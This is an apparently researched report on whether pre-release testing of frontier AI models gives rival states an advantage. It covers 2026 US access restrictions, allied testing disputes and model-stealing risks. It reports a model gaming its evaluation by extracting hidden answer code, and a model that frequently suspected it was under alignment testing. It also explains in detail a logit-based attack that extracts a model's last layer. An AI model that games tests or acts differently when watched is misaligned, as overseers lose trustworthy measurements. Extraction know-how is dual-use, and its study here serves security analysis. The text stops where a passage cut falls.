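# Does testing unreleased AI models give a rival state an intelligence advantage?

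## What is pre-release evaluation access, and why might it matter to a rival?

Pre-release evaluation access is permission for someone outside an AI developer to test a model before its general release. American developers have granted it since at least March 2023, the date of the earliest assessment that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, lists among its own in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The usual purpose is to learn, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back, whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or could itself escape human control.

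A tester with pre-release access sees what a model can do before almost anyone else. Few people object when the tester is a private organisation or a friendly government. Access is more contentious when the tester answers to a state that competes with the developer's own. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that many experts want such rivals to cooperate on AI safety, while others regard cooperation as an unacceptable risk to national security. In this report, the *host* is the developer whose model is under test, together with the state that developer answers to. The *tester* is the body that examines the model, and a *rival state* is one that competes with the host for strategic advantage.

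There is no public record of a rival state testing an unreleased American frontier model. The evidence is indirect and comes from disputes over who may test, from how quickly AI capabilities spread, and from older cases in which states or foreign firms saw sensitive technology early.

### Models, weights and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, typically a large language model, at the leading edge of capability. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, adopts this definition. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The larger version of V4, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them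 weights.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. DeepSeek publishes its weights for download. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs private, so customers send inputs to the company's computers and get outputs back. Outside tests usually work the same way, so the tester normally doesn't get a copy of the model.

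An evaluation is a systematic attempt to find out what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold under attack. A common format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In other evaluations, experts test the model for hours or days, or researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine.

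### From the first checkpoint to the report

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and later the final launch candidates. An early checkpoint gives assessors more time, but it may differ considerably from the released model.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the fullest public description of what happens next, covering the British government institute's first year of testing. Staff had little time with each model, so they designed the experiments and drafted the report before it arrived. They then worked on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model, by rewriting prompts, training the model further on particular tasks, and building software that let it use tools.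 Light automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Surprising results led to closer manual work, and the deepest studies could last several weeks. The institute then reported to the developer, ideally before release.

Outside evaluators often have little time with a model before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that access lasted from less than a week to more than 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the British institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

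In a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a setup guide, and written answers to questions about matters OpenAI had not made public. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited flaws in the test software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, and it relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. So even an experienced tester with generous access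 can remain unsure how capable a model is. Some of the most useful information came from OpenAI's staff and documents, and a rival would presumably want that information too.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors. They class unreleased models and their outputs as confidential and require written approval before an assessor publishes anything. Such a contract can restrain a firm that is subject to the courts and hopes for more work, but it would do much less to restrain an arm of a foreign government.

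### Who tests, and what they receive

In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and was renamed under President Trump. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

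Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, assessed 30 models in its first two years. Testing is voluntary for developers, although ministers have not ruled out a law requiring it, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, relies on statute. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Those powers cover models that are not yet on the market, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office's evaluation unit started with 36 people.

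A small group of private evaluators works alongside these public bodies. METR focuses on how much a model can do on its own, Apollo Research focuses on models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. METR takes no payment for its assessments. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, and some decline.

Most testers have black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access, which extends to the weights and other internals, is rarer. Even black-box testers often get a safeguards-off version that no customer can buy, with refusals and filters reduced or removed. Developers supply it because a commercial model refuses many dangerous requests and separate filters block others, so a test of the product may measure the refusals and miss the underlying ability. One common kind is the "helpful-only"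 model, which OpenAI describes as answering any request, even a harmful one. AISI considers such a version essential for its work, and NIST reports that developers frequently give one to CAISI. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack.

### The argument and the reply

The case against giving a rival this kind of access runs in four steps:

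1. The rival's tester works with the model before the public can.
2. The tester learns things that are not yet public, such as what the model can do, where its safeguards fail, or how the host built it.
3. The rival can act on that knowledge before the model's release.
4. What the rival gains, the host loses, because its lead shrinks or its systems become easier to attack.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the same worry more generally, saying that a state that leads in AI may refuse to cooperate because the work could improve a rival's capabilities relative to its own or expose sensitive information. Hurel and colleagues call exploitation by state-sponsored actors during outside testing a material risk. They drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, but did not interview rival governments.

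The second step is the easiest to accept. One stated purpose of CAISI's agreements is to help the US government understand AI capabilities and international competition in AI. If American officials can learn about the competition from test results, a rival's officials could learn something too. States without access also act as though it is valuable. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to American organisations and AISI in spring 2026, central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried that they were at a geopolitical disadvantage, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). That worry is weaker evidence than it looks, because a central bank may want such a model to find holes in its own defences and care little about what a test would reveal.

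Steps three and four matter much more. Knowledge gives a rival no lead if nobody can use it before it becomes public, and some of what a rival might learn, such as how to prevent an accident, could benefit the host.

The reply goes as follows:

1. Developers release most of the models they submit for testing within weeks or months, and a rival can then examine them for itself.
2. Researchers publish many of the methods behind the models, and developers and testers publish many of the results.
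3. A rival without early access would therefore soon know most of what a tester knows.
4. In the meantime it could do little with the knowledge, because training a new model or redirecting a research programme takes longer than the wait.

AISI tested GPT-5.5, for example, before its release in April 2026, and published its main finding by the end of release week. It found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. That same week, DeepSeek said its own V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. A rival that close gains little time from early access. Nobody needs inside access to a developer to learn how to test models, either. METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series without either company's involvement, and AISI gives away the software it uses to run its tests.

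The first step of the reply has exceptions, however. CAISI's evaluations include state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models in an exercise that was not tied to any product launch. If a model is never released, a rival cannot get the same access just by waiting. The rival may also be unable to use a model that has been released. In April 2026, Anthropic began checking some users' identities to curb use from countries such as China and Russia. The version without safeguards normally stays private even after release, so a rival outside the test would have to break the safeguards itself.

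### What counts as an advantage

The argument and the reply both depend on the rival's *counterfactual advantage*, which is what it can do with access minus what it could have done without it. The estimate of what it could have done without access must include everything it would have had anyway, such as published papers, the released model, its own research and whatever its spies bring in. Government testers already reason this way about criminals. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, set out to measure the "counterfactual impact" of models on bad actors, because a model that repeats what a search engine already offers adds little danger.

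Suppose a rival's institute receives a model on 1 March and the developer puts it on general sale on 12 April. On the first day, the testers discover that it can solve a kind of chip-design problem that earlier models could not. Their head start is six weeks, the time between first access and the date they would have learned the same thing another way. If the rival's engineers would have spent those weeks the same way without the news, the counterfactual advantage is zero, however secret the finding was. If the news leads them to abandon a failing approach six weeks sooner, the advantage is six weeks' work on one project.

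### Allies, rivals and go-betweens

How much harm a finding can do depends on which country has it. An ally that learns a model can break into a certain kind of network may repair networks on which the host also depends. Even so, Washington has not always assumed that an ally's access is harmless. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. The White House had reportedly dropped the request by mid-October.

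A rival could benefit in two ways. Its own testers could take part, choosing the questions, following up on surprising results, and developing a feel for the model that no report conveys. Or the rival could learn from an ally's tests through a spy, a breach or a careless colleague, but it would then get only what leaked, perhaps a set of results or a login. Charnock and colleagues describe a milder form of this leakage between companies, in which evaluators who work for several developers unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

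A host that lets a rival's own testers examine a model protects itself mainly by limiting what it shows them, but when an ally does the testing, the host also depends on how well the ally keeps secrets. To protect this information, AISI limits each test to a named list of staff on a need-to-know basis, gives every developer and every pre-release exercise a code name, and hires specialists to try to break into its systems.

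## What have governments done about foreign testers, and why?

In 2026, American officials and developers had to decide several times whether foreigners could use or examine a new model. Anthropic turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Most of the restrictions that followed affected allies and ordinary customers, and the officials who explained them talked mainly about the security of American computer systems.

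### The request in Singapore

In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Claude Mythos Preview at a closed-door meeting in Singapore. Anthropic had kept the model off general sale because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, was hosting the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial discussion that often helps prepare for formal talks. The New York Times first reported the request in May, and telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarised the story. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Staff at the White House National Security Council were alarmed by it.

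Anthropic reportedly refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model*. The article says about 40 institutions had access, all American or British. So the refusal was the company's decision, not a government ruling.

This is the closest case on the public record to a rival state asking to test an unreleased American model. However, the officials' view of Beijing's role is a judgement, and neither summary includes the evidence behind it or the think tank's reason for wanting the model. The think tank would have needed the same login whether it wanted to evaluate Mythos, use it to repair Chinese software or use it to attack American software.

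### Thirty days for Washington

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things, one of which was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and defends sensitive government networks, would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

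The other was a voluntary arrangement under which a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The draft had allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the original order could hurt American competitiveness.

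The order's two stated reasons that bear on foreign access are to harden government and private computer systems against outside threats and to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Its instructions deal mostly with the first. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise defending military, intelligence and civilian federal networks, and to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

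The second reason is closer to the fear that a rival might learn how a model was built. In the section on testing, though, the protections for intellectual property apply to the American government's own access, along with requirements on confidentiality and insider risk. These measures are evidently meant to keep a model from leaking through a friendly tester. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It adds that developers who take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. A foreign government with a similar role could ask the same questions.

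The White House never published the arrangement. People briefed on it told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited access for employees and detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over versions as close to public release as possible.

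Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether the framework ruled out any sharing of models with foreign governments.

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of their early-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

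### The June export directive

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The directive, quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, a general-use model of the Mythos class, had been on the market for three days. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented.

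An administration official told Axios, for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the decision came after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (bypass its safeguards). The administration tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, failed, and turned to export controls. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was more secure, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

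An alleged link between the directive and China remains unconfirmed. In Axios's account, the official gave the jailbreak as the reason and didn't mention China. RUSI describes a disagreement over a flaw that adversaries could exploit, but names no adversary that had done so.

The directive was not aimed at testers, and at least one of the two models was already on sale. It is still useful evidence, because banning foreign employees would have been a poor way to protect training secrets, since an engineer who helped build a model still knows the methods after losing access to it. The ban makes more sense as an attempt to control who could run a powerful hacking tool, although nationality is a crude filter for that, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak just as well as a foreign one.

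The administration's requests went beyond Anthropic and beyond foreign access. By 25 June it had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

### Britain waits behind Washington

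By early September, Anthropic had not given Britain's AISI its newer model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its systems were secure before partners received the models. According to Stan, the official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

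That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record, since the institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April and had taken part in Anthropic's earlier pre-release testing. American officials may have tested each model first and finished early enough for the British institute to test it before release too. If they didn't, the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Anthropic presented the delay as temporary. It limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to reach more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. But even a temporary delay can defeat the purpose of a pre-release test. Charnock and colleagues found that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unless the developer postpones its launch, a 30-day American review could easily use up all the time a British tester would normally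 get.

The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep it (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Telegraph had reported a day earlier that Narayan had lobbied privately for the reversal. It also reported that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

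Neither account gives the terms, such as whether AISI would now test alongside American officials or after them. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but warned that a country dependent on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Access did resume. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it had missed. In 96% of cases, that version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The result matters to Anthropic as much as to Britain, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside a test.

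### Talks with Beijing

During these disputes, the United States and China were also discussing AI safety. At the presidents' meeting in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would establish a safety protocol. He argued that Washington could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). On 20 September, he proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side alert the other to AI incidents. Export controls on chips were not open to negotiation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

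Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at their summit in Washington later that week. They agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November. The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue".

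The agreement also lacked detail. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, by 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that some analysts nevertheless thought the working groups worthwhile because they could stop problems from escalating.

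In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The phrase refers to methods, which officials can share without giving anyone access to a model. An American evaluator could, for instance, explain how to set up a simulated corporate network and score a model's attack on it. AISI already gives its testing software away, so the host might lose very little from such an exchange.

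Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

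Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions the two countries sharing testing practices or giving each other access to their models. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Afterwards, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

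### A worry about timing

In June and again in September, officials gave essentially the same reason for holding models back, that American systems had to be secure first. A model that finds software flaws quickly helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, so whoever gets the model first can act before the other side is ready. If American agencies receive it 30 days early, they have up to that long to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before a wider group can use it to look for them.

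The case for withholding the model becomes much weaker once the repairs are done, and the official who spoke to Axios in June thought that might be only weeks away. The stated reason therefore supports one claim in the fourth step of the argument against rival access, that the host's systems become easier to attack. It gives almost no support to the step's other claim, that the host's lead in building models shrinks.

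Access to a model that can find security flaws might help someone break into an American network soon, while knowing how to run a cybersecurity test doesn't. This difference may also explain why an administration that made Britain wait for models in September could offer in November to compare testing methods with China.

However, the official reason does not fully explain the September request. AISI belongs to an ally and limits each test to a named list of staff, and nobody has suggested that it would attack American networks. Its access could endanger those networks if the model or AISI's findings leaked from Britain, but the official who spoke to Politico did not make that argument in the remarks Stan reports. The comment about American companies sounds more like a claim to a right to go first. Officials would have made the same request if they wanted leverage over an ally, or simply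 disliked foreigners knowing more than they did about an American model.

In the reported explanations, no official argued that a foreign tester might learn how a model was trained. That doesn't show that nobody in Washington worries about it, because the threshold for covered models is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the executive order mentions the theft of intellectual property by adversaries. Officials may also have reasons for refusing China that would be insulting or irrelevant if applied to Britain. The public record supports a narrower conclusion, that American officials believe a few weeks' head start on a powerful model is worth protecting when the model is good at hacking.

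The effect of refusing a rival's testers also depends on what else the rival can get. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the developers' security is too weak to stop a hostile state from taking their models. If he is right, a determined state might obtain the weights, which would give it far more than a few days of supervised testing. Strict rules for testers would then protect less than they seem to, unless the developers also improved their own security.

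### The cost to allies

RUSI's main objection concerns accountability. It accepts that governments have legitimate reasons to examine frontier models and that there are reasonable arguments for giving some users more access than others. But the American arrangement rests on a classified threshold, so an ally or company disadvantaged by it can't see or contest the criteria. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office demands access under a published law. It also warns that developers are easier to pressure when they negotiate individually with Washington, without a common standard for access. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk, was especially poorly placed to refuse a "voluntary" request.

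A second objection is that the restrictions push other countries towards alternatives. In June, foreign users learned that they could lose a leading model overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its government. RUSI, a think tank, links this to the drive for home-grown AI in Europe, where the European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty. In Britain, a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring full independence.

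Other countries may turn to open models, and many of the most popular are Chinese. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that Singapore's national programme builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. An American policy meant to deny China an advantage could therefore win customers for Chinese developers. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Qwen was free and capable before June, and RUSI does not show that any country switched because of the directive.

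Excluding testers can also make models less safe. RUSI argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find jailbreaks. A claimed jailbreak prompted the June directive, so on this view an administration worried about weak safeguards has good reason to let additional trusted testers look for them before release. But each new tester also increases the risk that a model or a finding will leak, which AISI's precautions reduce but don't eliminate.

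RUSI's last complaint is that the argument over early access distracts from models that anyone can already use. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and software it had built around the model. The attackers needed no privileged access, and simple measures such as better authentication might do more against such groups than keeping a new model secret for another month. RUSI also cautions that a strong score in a pre-release test doesn't establish how useful a model would be in a real operation. But it concedes that closed models are still better at the hardest work of turning software flaws into attacks, which is the ability Washington was trying to hold back.

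## Does testing a model reveal how it was built?

In their public explanations, American officials did not mention the risk that foreign testers might learn how to build a frontier model, though developers worry about it a good deal. A rival could obtain a working copy of a developer's model, or it could learn how the model was made and use that knowledge to build its own model and then a better one.

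A tester who can only send questions and read answers learns a lot about what a model can do but rather little about how the developer built it. The developer's documents and staff are much better sources on how it was built. The model's internals are more useful for this than its answers, but less useful than the documents and staff.

### Rating each kind of access

Hurel and colleagues use a scheme devised by Charnock and colleagues that sorts access into three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access can add the probabilities behind each output, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own examples) and more detailed documents about training and safeguards. Full white-box access includes the training data, the developer's design notes and the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers and connections).

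They then rated how much each kind of access would help an adversary, in a grid they call the Access–Risk Matrix. Two of its risk categories matter here. Model theft means getting a working copy by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training methods, data and alignment techniques to build a similar model. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main route, and low means it helps only indirectly or a little.

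| What the evaluator gets | Model theft | Capability reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated |
| System prompts and settings | Not rated | Not rated |
| Training data and methods | Not rated | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium |
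| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low |

Training data and methods get a higher rating for reconstruction than the weights do. That makes sense, because the weights result from training and contain no record of the choices that led to them. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, since an adversary could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. But such sabotage would teach a rival little about how to train a model.

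The ratings call for some caution. Hurel and colleagues, who describe them as indicative, based them on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts. Google supported the project. The matrix covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators or law enforcement. A state's testers might get more out of the same access, because they could pass a hint to engineers at home who are training their own frontier model, or combine it with whatever the state's spies had collected. The matrix is therefore more useful for comparing kinds of access than for estimating what a rival state would learn from any of them.

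### Answers and visible reasoning

Even plain answers contain clues to a model's training. A model that is far better at formal proofs than at other mathematics was probably trained on a lot of formal proofs. A tester can estimate when the training data end by asking about recent events. Some models also repeat passages from their training data word for word, as researchers have shown with OpenAI's early GPT-2 and later with commercial models. A fast, cheap model is likely to be smaller than a slow, expensive one, although better chips or a developer's willingness to lose money could also explain the difference.

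These clues leave out most of what a rival would want to know. The tester can't tell whether the proofs came from textbooks, paid mathematicians or another model, how the developer filtered them, or how many other approaches it tried first. A memorised passage shows that one document was in the training data, but not what else was there or in what proportions.

Pre-release testers sometimes get material that customers never do. If they have both an early checkpoint and a launch candidate, and coding scores double between the two while chemistry scores stay flat, they can guess that the last stage of training focused on coding. If they have a version without safeguards, they can see what the safeguards change, but not how the developer trained them in. Hurel and colleagues give evaluation results a medium rating because the results reveal the range of a model's capabilities and the direction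 in which its developer is moving.

A model's raw chain of thought, which METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative than its final answer. A tester can see how the model divides up a problem, when it checks its work and when it gives up, and a rival could train its own model to work the same way. The chain of thought may also contain signs of how training went, such as an expectation that a grader will want the answer in a particular format. But it doesn't include the tasks the model practised on or the rules the developer used to reward it.

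Visible reasoning may also be getting less useful to outsiders. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, OpenAI has found that its better models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to read.

### Output probabilities, a measured case

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the developer's ordinary interface for under $20. Developers have since changed their interfaces, so the attack is now mainly of historical interest, but the method illustrates well what an outsider can and can't work out from a model's outputs.

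A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it reduces the text so far to a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer turns that list into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The calculation for the scores is

scores = **W** × hidden state

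where **W** is a grid of weights with *l* rows and *h* columns. The number *h* is the model's width.

The attack works because *h* is much smaller than *l*. For example, a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5 tokens produces five scores for every prompt, but calculates all five from just two numbers. Once an attacker has the scores for two sufficiently different prompts, the scores for any other prompt will be a mixture of those two sets. The attacker can therefore find a model's width by counting how many sets of scores it takes before every new set is a mixture of earlier ones.

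For a real model, the attacker collects scores for more than *h* random prompts and uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to count how many sets of scores are independent. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose width is public. The count rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the true width. The same calculation also gives the attacker **W**, apart from an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

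Commercial interfaces didn't show every score, so the researchers had to work them out indirectly. OpenAI's interface gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers raise any token's score. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time until all four joined the most likely token in the top five. They then compared each of the four with the most likely token, subtracted the boost they had given it, and moved on to the next four.

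Carlini and colleagues got these results for five OpenAI models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission beforehand. It confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. They deleted the data afterwards.

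The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the researchers also tried the method, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or roughly 0.4% of the model's 65 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers behind it, and thought that knowing the last layer had no immediate practical consequences. The width is arguably more useful to a competitor, because it gives a clue to the model's total size. Neither result reveals anything about the training data or the training method.

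Other researchers have recovered the decoding algorithm (the rule for picking each token from the probabilities) and some of the prompts developers used in fine-tuning, according to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024).

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed include stopping customers from boosting tokens and viewing log-probabilities in the same request, and padding the last layer so that an attacker overestimates the model's width.

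A pre-release test could make this attack possible again if the developer let testers see probabilities that it hides from customers. But a developer that keeps logs should notice the attack, because it looks very different from an ordinary evaluation. Finding ada's width took up to 2 million queries and finding GPT-3.5's took up to 40 million, and the queries consisted of random prompts with boosts for a few tokens at a time.

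### Fine-tuning and the model's internals

With fine-tuning access, the tester supplies examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on them, usually without handing over the weights. The tester learns how easily the model picks up a new skill and how much training it takes to remove its refusals. If a skill appears after a few hundred examples, the model probably had most of it already. Fine-tuning is therefore a good way to discover what a model could do, but it doesn't show where the skill came from. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could compare the model's last layer before and after fine-tuning might infer some details of the fine-tuning service. The attacker still wouldn't know how the developer trained the original model.

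A tester who can read a model's internals can answer most questions about its architecture. The shapes of the weight files show the number of layers, their width, and whether the developer divided the model into specialised parts called experts. The tester can also study activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input, to see how it handles a problem.

A rival that could copy the weights would have less need to know how the model was built, because it could run the model. If the developer allowed inspection only on a locked-down system, the rival might learn the architecture without getting the model. Anyone can already inspect an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's V4, but the download doesn't include the training data or a list of failed experiments.

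Access to the computers that run the model would reveal a little more. Hurel and colleagues note that it would show what hardware the model needs. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

### Documents and staff

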